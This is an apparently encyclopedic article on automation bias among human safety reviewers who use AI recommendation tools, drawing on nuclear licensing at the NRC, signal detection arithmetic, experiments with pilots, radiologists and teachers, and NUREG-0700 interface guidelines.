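# Automation bias and reviewer engagement in interfaces for safety review

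## How safety reviewers work with machine recommendations

A safety reviewer examines the evidence that a design, machine or planned operation is safe, and decides whether it may go ahead. Engineers at a nuclear regulator do this with reactor applications. Radiologists do something similar with scans, as do airport staff who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. A newer group of reviewers approves or stops the steps that AI agents propose, where an agent is a program that carries out long tasks largely on its own. Many reviewers used to start with the raw evidence, but more and more of them now start with something a machine has produced from it, such as a marked item, a summary or a draft conclusion.

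Safety reviewers receive machine recommendations through a human-system interface, the displays, alarms and controls a person uses to work with a technical system. The term is common in power plant control rooms, for which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes design guidance, but it also covers a web page with a list of findings and an "accept" button. The interface's design matters because of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves, and make errors as a result. A reviewer who only approves what the screen proposes adds very little to the review.

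### The reviewer's task

Nuclear licensing is an unusually well-documented example of safety review because the NRC publishes its procedures. Under its *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), a project manager coordinates the review of a requested change to a licence, and technical reviewers examine the parts within their specialisms. The reviewers write a safety evaluation, which must explain the regulatory and technical basis for the staff's findings. Managers estimate the review hours in advance, agree milestone dates and compare the hours reviewers charge with the estimate.

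Much of a reviewer's skill is noticing what an application leaves out. The NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) lets reviewers question an applicant when information is missing, incomplete, inconsistent or unclear. They may also ask for the inputs to an applicant's calculation to run their own. Every question needs a regulatory basis and a clear connection to the decision. The standard is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, which explicitly does not mean zero risk.

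In an example from the same instruction, a plant's owner had listed eleven radionuclides that it did not expect to find in the air where it handles fuel. The reviewer could not see why some of them would be absent, given what the spent fuel pool would hold and the related radionuclides that the owner had included. If the list was wrong, workers might receive significantly higher doses. The reviewer had to know enough about spent fuel to notice that these absences were odd, because nothing in the passage looked false.

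### What a machine can give a reviewer

A flag is the least a machine can offer. It marks an item as needing attention, but the reviewer still has to open the item and judge it. A summary condenses many pages into a few, which requires choosing what to leave out. A reviewer can check every sentence of a summary against its source and still not learn what it omits.

A proposed finding states a conclusion, such as "the application meets requirement 212, for the reasons given in section 5.3", so the reviewer sees the conclusion before the evidence. Approving a proposed action, such as sending a question to the applicant or deleting a file, changes something beyond the reviewer's screen, and sometimes the change can't be undone. Proposed findings and proposed actions are both recommendations, and a single tool may well produce both kinds.

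### Tools on the regulator's side

The NRC's own tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot for its staff. The agency launched it in August 2025, according to *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), an article by FedScoop, a government technology news site. It runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the open web.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, NRC branch chief Nakanishi describes how the agency is adapting SimplifAI for reviewing applications for power uprates, which are permissions to run existing reactors at higher power. The review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches, and the NRC wants to finish it in under twelve months. For this work it has made two "companions", versions of SimplifAI that combine standing instructions, a curated set of documents and ready-made prompts.

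One companion serves project managers. With one sample prompt, a manager asks it for a one-page, plain-language summary of the plant, the proposed changes and the reasons for them. With another, the manager asks it to sort each numbered section of an application into one of three bins, using the NRC's criteria for a graded review, in which reviewers spend more effort on some sections than on others. The model must explain each choice and name the criterion behind it. The resulting table proposes which sections people should examine closely, although it looks administrative. A mistake in it could affect the review before any engineer has opened the section concerned.

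The companion for technical reviewers compares an application with precedents, checks it against questions the NRC has asked before, extracts the relevant parts of the plant's licensing basis and offers templates for the evaluation. Past questions are a sensible place to start, but checking against them would probably reveal the radionuclide problem only if someone had asked something similar before.

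It is harder to establish how far such tools have entered real reviews. Nakanishi reports that staff were testing prompts on current applications. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists power uprates, licence renewals and repeat reviews of advanced reactors among the uses under way or in development. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) adds acceptance reviews (the first check that an application is complete enough to examine) and pilot AI agents for 2026. But in March 2026 Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop that most uses were still pilots. By September the NRC was still "exploring" efficiencies in licensing, according to its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She wants staff to know how to validate and challenge the output, and when human judgement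 must prevail.

The NRC's public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, has four entries. SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot are in use, and the other two entries cover access to, or tests of, commercial models. The NRC states there that the tools do not substitute for professional judgement. This policy is reasonable, but it would take measurement to show whether reviewers follow it when a deadline is close. Neither the inventory nor Nakanishi's slides give an error rate for the tools or a count of how often reviewers overrule them.

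The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On its *Super Intelligence* (2026) page, the NRC attributes the wording to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and says the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The NRC's earlier version of the inventory, *How We Are Using AI* (last reviewed in January 2026), has the same four entries at the same stages and differs only in vocabulary.

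### Tools on the applicant's side

Other tools write the documents that reviewers will have to read. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that one of them, Everstar's Gordian, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that, by the department's account, usually takes a team four to six weeks. The project team had Gordian convert the preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own authorisation process, into the form of an NRC licence application. The result was chapter 5 of such an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Gordian retrieves passages from source documents, then writes text that cites them, with experts' written instructions governing each step. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators,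 though the department's announcement does not.

An expert then read the chapter. The department reports that it showed quality, rigour and depth. Its spokesperson was more measured with Nuclear News, relaying the expert's view that the chapter was "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", or first issue. The spokesperson also said that Gordian needed improvement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges, a weakness the department left out of its announcement. The plant normally runs within the operating range and must not pass the safety limit. A draft that confuses the two can have a plausible number, with a citation, in the expected place, so a reader who does not know the subject may not notice the error.

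The demonstration is good evidence that a machine can draft at this length and speed, but weak evidence about accuracy. It rests on one document and one expert's reported verdict, with no published count of errors, and the one-day figure covers the writing but not the checking. The department told Nuclear News that it plans to use AI for first drafts and shift experts' work to refining and reviewing them. It also plans a "reviewing agent" to compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance before submission, and a rubric that would give Gordian's performance a confidence grade.

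Applicants already have their own checking tools. Miller (2025), in *From Buzzword to Bottom Line*, presents one from the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes. A language model extracts requirements from regulatory documents that the user uploads. The user reviews and edits the list, then uploads a draft submission for the tool to assess against it. A more detailed version links each result to the passages behind it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, arranged a six-month trial for its members. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, describe the tool as checking how well a document addresses each requirement. The programme for the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 talk on lessons from the institute's "RegCheckr" pilot, apparently the same project.

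In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) proposes placing AI agents between applicants and the NRC. His team at Argonne National Laboratory analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and concluded that 95 per cent of the exchanges between applicant and regulator involved no blocking issue. He argues that agents could settle those exchanges, and projects a cost of $28 million and a duration of 15 months, compared with $500 million and seven years for an earlier application by NuScale. These projections are his own estimates for a system the NRC has not adopted. His argument also depends on reviewers or others being able to identify the remaining 5 per cent early.

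A competent reviewer can find a drafting tool's mistakes in the evidence, but a reviewing tool's mistakes affect how the reviewer understands that evidence, and there may be nobody later in the process to notice them. Gordian had access to the NRC's document system, and SimplifAI answers from NRC documents, so a drafting tool and a reviewing tool might misinterpret the same guidance in the same way, although this has not been reported.

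Much depends on who does the checking. The NRC is losing a good deal of knowledge as staff leave, and it expects SimplifAI to offset the loss. "The people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks," Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing, as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Miller noticed that younger staff took readily to his firm's earlier chatbot, which filled gaps in their knowledge, while older staff hesitated to accept its answers because the model might have invented them. This is a salesman's impression, not a study, but if it holds more widely, the keenest users of such tools are also the least equipped to catch their errors.

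### An invented case: 400 requirements

None of these sources reports how often a tool is right, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an application meets 380 of its 400 requirements and fails the other 20, but nobody knows yet which ones. A tool like Miller's flags the requirements it classifies as unmet.

| | Unmet requirements (20) | Met requirements (380) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool raises a flag | 18 hits | 19 false alarms |
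| Tool raises no flag | 2 misses | 361 correct rejections |

The tool flags 18 of the 20 real problems, a hit rate H of 0.90, and mistakenly flags 19 of the 380 sound items, a false-alarm rate F of 0.05. Just over half of its 37 flags are wrong, even though most people would call it a good tool, because sound items so heavily outnumber unsound ones that even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The other 363 requirements carry no flag, but two of them are unmet. A reviewer who accepted all of the tool's output would send the applicant 19 needless questions and approve an application with two undetected failures.

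The case assumes that the list of 400 requirements is complete. If a tool extracts the requirements itself, any requirement it fails to extract will not appear in the table, even as a miss.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate alone cannot show how good a tool or a reviewer is, because anyone can reach 1.00 by reporting a problem everywhere. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, addresses this by measuring sensitivity (how well someone tells problems from non-problems) separately from the criterion (how much evidence they need before they report a problem).

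A simple model of review assumes that each requirement leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero for met requirements and on a higher value, d', for unmet ones. The reviewer reports a problem whenever suspicion exceeds a cut-off, k. The distance between the centres, d', is the sensitivity. The further apart the curves are, the less they overlap and the fewer mistakes the reviewer has to make.

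Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates reveal it. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve below which a proportion p of cases lies, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is -1.28. Under the model, z(F) = -k and z(H) = d' - k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

d' = z(H) - z(F)

The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, k - d'/2, which works out as:

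c = -[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A reviewer with a positive c needs quite a lot of evidence before reporting a problem, while one with a negative c reports readily. For the tool in the table, d' is 2.93 and c is 0.18.

Two hypothetical reviewers check the same 400 requirements without the tool. The first has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is -1.28, d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is -(0.84 - 1.28)/2 = 0.22. The second has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, so d' is also 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, but c is -(1.28 - 0.84)/2 = -0.22.

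The two reviewers are equally good at telling met requirements from unmet ones, and differ only in how much evidence they need before raising a query. The second finds 18 of the 20 unmet requirements where the first finds 16, but also queries 76 met requirements where the first queries 38. If these were the same reviewer before and after a new interface was introduced, an evaluation that counted only the unmet requirements found would make the interface appear to improve the reviewer's judgment, when it had only made the reviewer more willing to object.

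Neither a low nor a high cut-off for raising questions is correct in itself. A missed failure may end up in an operating plant, which is a reason to set the cut-off low. But a needless question takes up the applicant's and the staff's time, and the NRC's insistence that every question be necessary for the decision probably encourages a higher cut-off.

Twenty unmet requirements are also a small sample for estimating d'. If the tool had flagged 17 of them instead of 18, its d' would have dropped from 2.93 to 2.68, so a single requirement can make one tool look clearly better than another.

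## What counts as automation bias

In the invented case, the tool raises 19 needless flags and misses two failures. These become the reviewer's mistakes only if she lets them stand. If she does so because she relied on the tool's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence herself, that is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error.

An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose one of the two missed failures is a radiation dose calculation that the applicant based on an outdated plant layout. The tool does not flag it, and the reviewer spends her hours on the 37 flagged requirements and never opens the calculation. An error of commission means following a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. For example, the tool might flag a requirement for emergency lighting as unmet, and the reviewer might ask the applicant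 about it even though the answer is in a section she has already read.

Whether an error counts as one of omission or commission depends partly on what the interface displays. If the interface printed "met" beside every unflagged requirement, overlooking the dose calculation would count as an error of commission, although the reviewer would have done the same thing.

A missed problem isn't enough to show automation bias, either. The first hypothetical reviewer in the previous section misses one unmet requirement in five with no tool. An investigator needs some reason to think the reviewer would have caught the problem without the tool before attributing the miss to it, so the most useful experiments include a group with no aid.

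Complacency is related to automation bias, but it can occur without any error. A complacent reviewer checks a system less than the task requires, usually after it has worked well for a long time, and she may do this for years without making a mistake. Trust is an attitude and doesn't determine behavior, so a reviewer can distrust a tool and still accept its output because checking is tedious.

A reviewer can also accept a tool's recommendation to protect herself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many doubted that the tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Paying more attention to the evidence would not change that behaviour, since they already doubt the tools.

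### Students with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment with an unaided group in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same study. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to do.

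The eight runs included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was fallible and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but her mean implies 59.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instrument that contradicted the aid was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

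Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Based on the means in the report, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid that was wrong on about one event in five would have had no net benefit.

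This arithmetic treats all events as equally important, which is reasonable for a laboratory game. In a safety review, the events that the machine gets wrong may include the one failure that matters, and a higher average score would do little to make up for missing it. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit and operating a joystick. A second study of 144 students, some working in pairs, found a similar tendency, with participants following an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

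### Pilots and the engine fire

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

In a later study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine instruments stayed normal. All the pilots who faced the message shut the engine down. Afterwards they said such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, and many remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown.

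The pilots did not apply the standard they themselves had described, though shutting down an engine on a fire warning is understandable given what a real fire can do. Their false memories make the result more troubling, because if people can remember corroborating evidence that was never there, asking reviewers whether they checked a finding is a poor way to learn whether they did.

### An explanation from attention

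Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two human factors researchers, brought complacency and automation bias together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Their explanation centres on attention, and it runs in a loop:

1. A person comes to the task with some readiness to rely on automation. It depends on the person's attitudes and on the system, including how reliable it has been and how much of the work it does.
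2. Under the demands of the task, this readiness shifts attention away from the raw evidence. The person samples it less often, or looks at it without taking it in.
3. If the machine is right, nothing bad happens. The person has saved effort at no visible cost, and becomes readier to rely on the machine next time.
4. If the machine is wrong, the missing attention turns into an error. Where the machine was silent the person misses the problem, and where it gave a wrong recommendation the person may follow it.
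5. A failure that the person notices reduces the readiness to rely, and attention returns to the evidence, at least for a while.

The invented case shows how strong the third step can be. Of the 363 requirements without a flag, only two are unmet. A conscientious reviewer who opens 50 of them at random has about a three-in-four chance of finding neither. If she finds neither, she may reasonably wonder whether to repeat the extra work on the next application.

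Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in single tasks, such as reading scans for cancer and interpreting heart traces. Researchers had first thought of the bias mainly as a problem of divided attention, like that of a pilot watching several instruments. The finding is relevant to licensing reviewers, who often have just one document to read. Jovchevski and colleagues also relay Parasuraman and Manzey's observation that the bias tends to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis.

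Parasuraman and Manzey's model accounts well for people who don't look at the evidence, but less well for people who look, understand that the evidence contradicts the machine, and follow the machine anyway. They noted that there was little evidence on whether errors of commission came from giving the machine's output too much weight or from neglecting information people had looked at.

### Experts at their own work

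The strongest result with medical experts comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

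Experience helped here, but even the best group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. In the 1998 study of pilots, though, the more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, so experience doesn't reliably protect against automation bias. The radiologists' figures compare scans that had right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the difficult scans the same people would have misjudged unaided.

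Later tests have found smaller or different effects. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

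Physicians also failed to notice errors that showed up only across many patients. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues gave them an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. The physicians saw that outcomes were the same in both groups, yet they rated the treatment only moderately effective for the patients labelled less sensitive. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and Viñas told DHInsights, a health technology outlet, that the physicians missed this too. They did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. A licensing reviewer would be in a similar position if a tool made the same subtle mistake in every application.

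Some experts rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated their own reading and the AI's as statistically independent. That is a mistake when both are based on the same image, because a misleading shadow can fool both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. A person can therefore underrate an AI in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them.

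Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts a task unlike their usual work. The bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly, since people who gain by finishing quickly do as little as they can.

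The warning against applying figures from online workers to safety reviewers is sensible, but it rests on a count of a few varied studies with no common measure of the effect, and the breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The explanation also doesn't fit the radiologists in the 2023 study, who were rating mammograms, a normal part of their job. Plausibly, a stake in the outcome reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, particularly where the right answer is a matter of degree and a wrong suggestion looks defensible. None of these experiments tested licensing reviewers.

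### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

Some of the influence of a machine's recommendation comes from anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number or opinion they saw first, whoever supplied it. Separating anchoring from automation bias requires an experiment that keeps the recommendation the same and changes only its supposed source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that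 an algorithm had. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an algorithm, a difference of 14 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the algorithm label at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the 1.39-point gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

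Teachers who left the harsh suggested mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points below the fair mark. Those who attributed the 5 to a colleague were still almost 1.5 points off, so anchoring may well have mattered more than any special deference to algorithms. The experiment can't settle this, because every group saw a suggested mark before marking the work, and some teachers may have disagreed with the official scoring.

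The contrast between harsh and lenient marks also calls for caution because the estimate for lenient marks is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, from -0.63 to 0.41, includes the effect found for harsh marks. However, a joint analysis found a significant difference between the two conditions.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a university press account of the study, describes younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. In the paper, the effect is statistically significant in those groups and not in their counterparts, but the authors urge caution about the differences between groups because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Finding a significant effect in one group and not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ.

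The paper's explanation is also uncertain. It attributes much of the effect on harsh marks to the teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent, but teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both conditions, and they gave those ratings after choosing their own marks.

Many of the teachers failed to correct the mark fully even with an explicit checklist in front of them. This suggests that telling safety reviewers to treat the machine as they would a colleague would not solve most of the problem.

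### Excess trust or mental shortcuts

Researchers disagree about why people let a machine's output replace their own judgement. Mosier and her colleagues described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, people use the machine as a mental shortcut to save effort. On the rival account, which Jovchevski and colleagues trace to Parasuraman and Manzey among others, people trust the machine more than its performance warrants.

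Jovchevski and colleagues link each account to a different kind of case. In what they call weak automation bias, the user never consults the evidence that contradicts the machine, which they regard as a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, the user has seen the evidence but follows the machine anyway, which they attribute to excess trust.

Reasonable evidence supports the weak form. In a 2017 study, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because students consulted less of the information that could have verified the advice.

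The strong form is harder to demonstrate, because the researcher must know what the person believed before the advice arrived. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants judged how a partner was likely to behave and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when given advice to cooperate that supposedly came from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. The participants who followed the AI advice acted against a clear view they had already formed, so lack of effort can't fully explain their choice.

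Trust also explains only part of automation bias. The students in Skitka's study, as a group, underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. But students who thought that the aid made them more accurate tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility (0.66).

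In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants who made more errors under biased AI advice also tended to trust AI in health care more, with a correlation of 0.35. Both studies asked about these attitudes after the task, so following the AI's advice may have led participants to report more trust in AI.

Skitka and her colleagues suggested in 2000 how the two accounts might fit together. In their earlier work, a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted errors of commission when the contrary information was easy to see. When that information was harder to obtain, attention and effort mattered much more than beliefs. If they are right, the cause of an error depends on how hard the interface makes it to find contrary information. A reviewer who must search a 200-page document to contradict a tool would mostly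 fail by not searching. If the interface showed the contrary passage beside the recommendation, any failure would come from misjudging which to believe.

### Following a tool that is usually right

The definition is harder to apply to a reviewer who follows a tool because it is right more often than she is. The first hypothetical reviewer, for example, has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Working alone, she classifies 358 of the 400 requirements correctly, while the tool classifies 379 correctly. Reading a section, she correctly suspects that a requirement is unmet, but she drops her objection when she sees that the tool has not flagged it.

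Jovchevski and colleagues consider roughly this objection: someone who doubts her own judgement and defers to a system with a better record seems rational rather than biased. They answer that her confidence is irrelevant, because trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants. They judge this by outcomes, as in the pathology experiment. But a single bad outcome can't show that a policy of deferring was mistaken. Chance alone could easily produce even the pathologists' split of 38 worsened answers to 29 improved ones.

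Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive. He thinks an applicant is creditworthy, but an AI scoring system rates her as high risk. He defers to the system because it has generally served him well, ignoring a specific reason to doubt it in this case: he knows its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like hers. A nuclear reviewer would make the same mistake if she knew that a tool confused safety limits with operating ranges, as the Department of Energy's spokesperson said Gordian did, but relied on its average accuracy for a question about a safety limit.

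Without such a reason, it helps to work out whether the reviewer or the tool is usually right when they disagree. The following figures assume that their errors are independent, which is probably not quite true.

| Disagreement | Requirement unmet | Requirement met | How often the tool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects, tool raises no flag | 1.6 | 36.1 | 96% |
| Reviewer is satisfied, tool raises a flag | 3.6 | 17.1 | 17% |

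In the first row, 1.6 is the 20 unmet requirements times the tool's miss rate of 0.10 and the reviewer's hit rate of 0.80, and 36.1 is the 380 met requirements times the tool's correct-rejection rate of 0.95 and the reviewer's false-alarm rate of 0.10. The second row works the same way. The tool is more accurate overall, but when it raises a flag and the reviewer sees no problem, she is right about five times in six, because met requirements are so common. A good overall record alone therefore doesn't justify following a tool in every kind of disagreement.

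In the case described, the reviewer's belief was justified because she had examined the evidence and treated the tool's track record as further evidence. The tool is right in 96 per cent of disagreements like this one, so her reliance on it was justified and the result was unlucky. If she had never opened the section, the same miss would have been automation bias, because she would have relied on the lack of a flag from the tool instead of searching.

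Whether the reviewer should have dropped the question is a separate issue. Pursuing all such doubts would mean about 36 needless questions for every 1.6 real failures found, or roughly 23 to one. If letting a failure through is more than 23 times as bad as asking a needless question, she should ask even though she expects to be wrong. If she drops her doubts every time the tool flags nothing, then even if each decision looks sensible, the review will find neither of the two failures that the tool missed.

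## Control-room interface principles applied to recommendations

A reviewer may drop a sound objection, and the design of her screen affects how easily she can check whether she was right. The NRC has long experience of judging screens for safety work in power plants, but not in its own offices. Its staff use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700) to check that a plant's alarms, displays and controls suit the people who will work with them. The first version dates from 1981 and the third revision from July 2020. Plant operators use the interfaces that NRC reviewers judge, but in AI-assisted licensing the reviewers are the users.

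The guidelines fill 14 sections, on subjects from alarms to workstation layout. Each has a number, a title, a short review criterion, often an explanation or example, and a code for its source document. Guideline 9.1-4, "Current Goals", is typical. Its criterion is that the interface should contain information about the automation's current goals. In the example, a display shows that a controller is trying to keep the water level in a steam generator within a certain band, so an operator who sees the level outside the band knows that something may be wrong.

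This guidance is not legally binding, because the NRC puts binding requirements only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. It states that a review criterion "is not a requirement", and staff may accept a design that departs from one. A company that advertised its review tool as compliant with NUREG-0700 would therefore be making a useful claim, but only that the tool agrees with criteria that guide judgement, not that it meets a legal requirement.

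### The guidelines on automation

Section 9 contains 58 guidelines on automation, a term the NRC applies to aids for analysis and decision-making as well as systems that run equipment. Ten concern what a display should show about the automation, such as its inputs, its progress and its reliability in the present situation. Guideline 9.1-1 calls for a view of the automation together with the equipment it controls, and the NRC uses the example of a leaking tank to explain why. As long as an automatic system can pump in enough water, the level stays normal and operators may not notice the leak. When the pump can no longer keep up, they have to work out quickly whether the automation or the tank has failed.

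A document tool can hide a fault in much the same way. If an application gives two different values for the same temperature and the tool's summary reports only one, the summary looks consistent even though the application isn't. Such inconsistencies are one of the NRC's grounds for questioning an applicant.

The six guidelines on status indications cover the conditions required before automation starts, its failure to start, changes in its status, and cautions about its use. Failure to start also matters in document review. If a tool skips an appendix because the file is damaged, the reviewer needs a notice saying so, because the skipped appendix will have no flags and will look the same as one with no problems.

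Another twelve guidelines deal with control. In most cases people should be able to stop the automation, redirect it, take over from it and ask for the basis of its recommendations. Under guideline 9.3-12, the automation should also monitor its users, where possible, and alert them to potential errors of commission and omission. The NRC uses these terms more broadly than researchers on automation bias do, to mean any wrong action and any failure to take a needed one, whether or not a machine was involved.

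The guidelines on modes are meant to keep people from acting on a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in. They fit the NRC's two SimplifAI companions fairly well. A reviewer who thought she was using the technical companion, with its precedents and past questions, might give too much weight to an answer from the project managers' companion. Section 9 also describes levels of automation and arrangements that let people change the level as they work. One level is operation by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves.

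The control-room system most similar to an AI reviewing tool is the computerized operator support system, which is covered by nine NRC guidelines in Section 9.7. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) says that the versions developed at Idaho National Laboratory make rapid assessments and computations and give operators recommendations, but take no action themselves. Under the NRC's guidelines, users should be able to understand such a system's logic, question it, control how much detail its explanations contain, and see how certain it is. The system should also alert them when a problem is beyond its capabilities.

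All nine guidelines are attributed to a 1994 report and are noticeably dated. Guideline 9.7-7 describes a system that can list each rule it used and link that rule to a particular conclusion. A program built from explicit rules can do this, but a language model has no such list, though it will readily generate text that looks like one. The SimplifAI prompt comes close to this guideline by requiring a reason and a named criterion for each sorting decision. However, the reason is also generated text, so a reviewer can't assume that it records how the model made the choice.

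Section 9.8 has four guidelines on fitting the automation into users' other work. Users should have procedures for when the automation degrades or fails, and easy access to reference material. The automation should use the same terms and conventions as their main displays.

### General principles and the division of work

In Appendix A, the NRC provides 18 general principles for designs that the detailed guidelines do not cover well. An AI finding on a licence application is one such design. Most of the principles, such as consistency, simplicity and useful feedback, are uncontroversial, but two seem to conflict when applied to a recommendation.

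The "Response Workload" principle is that a system should require as few actions as possible to complete a task. A screen with a proposed finding and a single "accept" button fully meets this principle. But it conflicts with "Cognitive Compatibility", the principle that people should have purposeful and meaningful tasks, with enough work to maintain vigilance, because a reviewer who presses "accept" 400 times does very little purposeful work despite the number of actions.

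The NRC's distinction between primary and secondary tasks helps resolve this. The primary task is the work itself, which in a plant means monitoring, deciding and controlling. Secondary tasks are what people do to manage the interface, such as moving windows and searching for the right display. Response workload belongs with the secondary tasks. A licensing reviewer's primary task includes reading the applicant's calculation, while finding it in a 200-page file is a secondary task. A designer who follows the principles would make the calculation easier to find without making it easier to skip. The "Task Compatibility" and "Cognitive Workload" principles also both include access to the raw data behind a processed display, so people can confirm what it shows.

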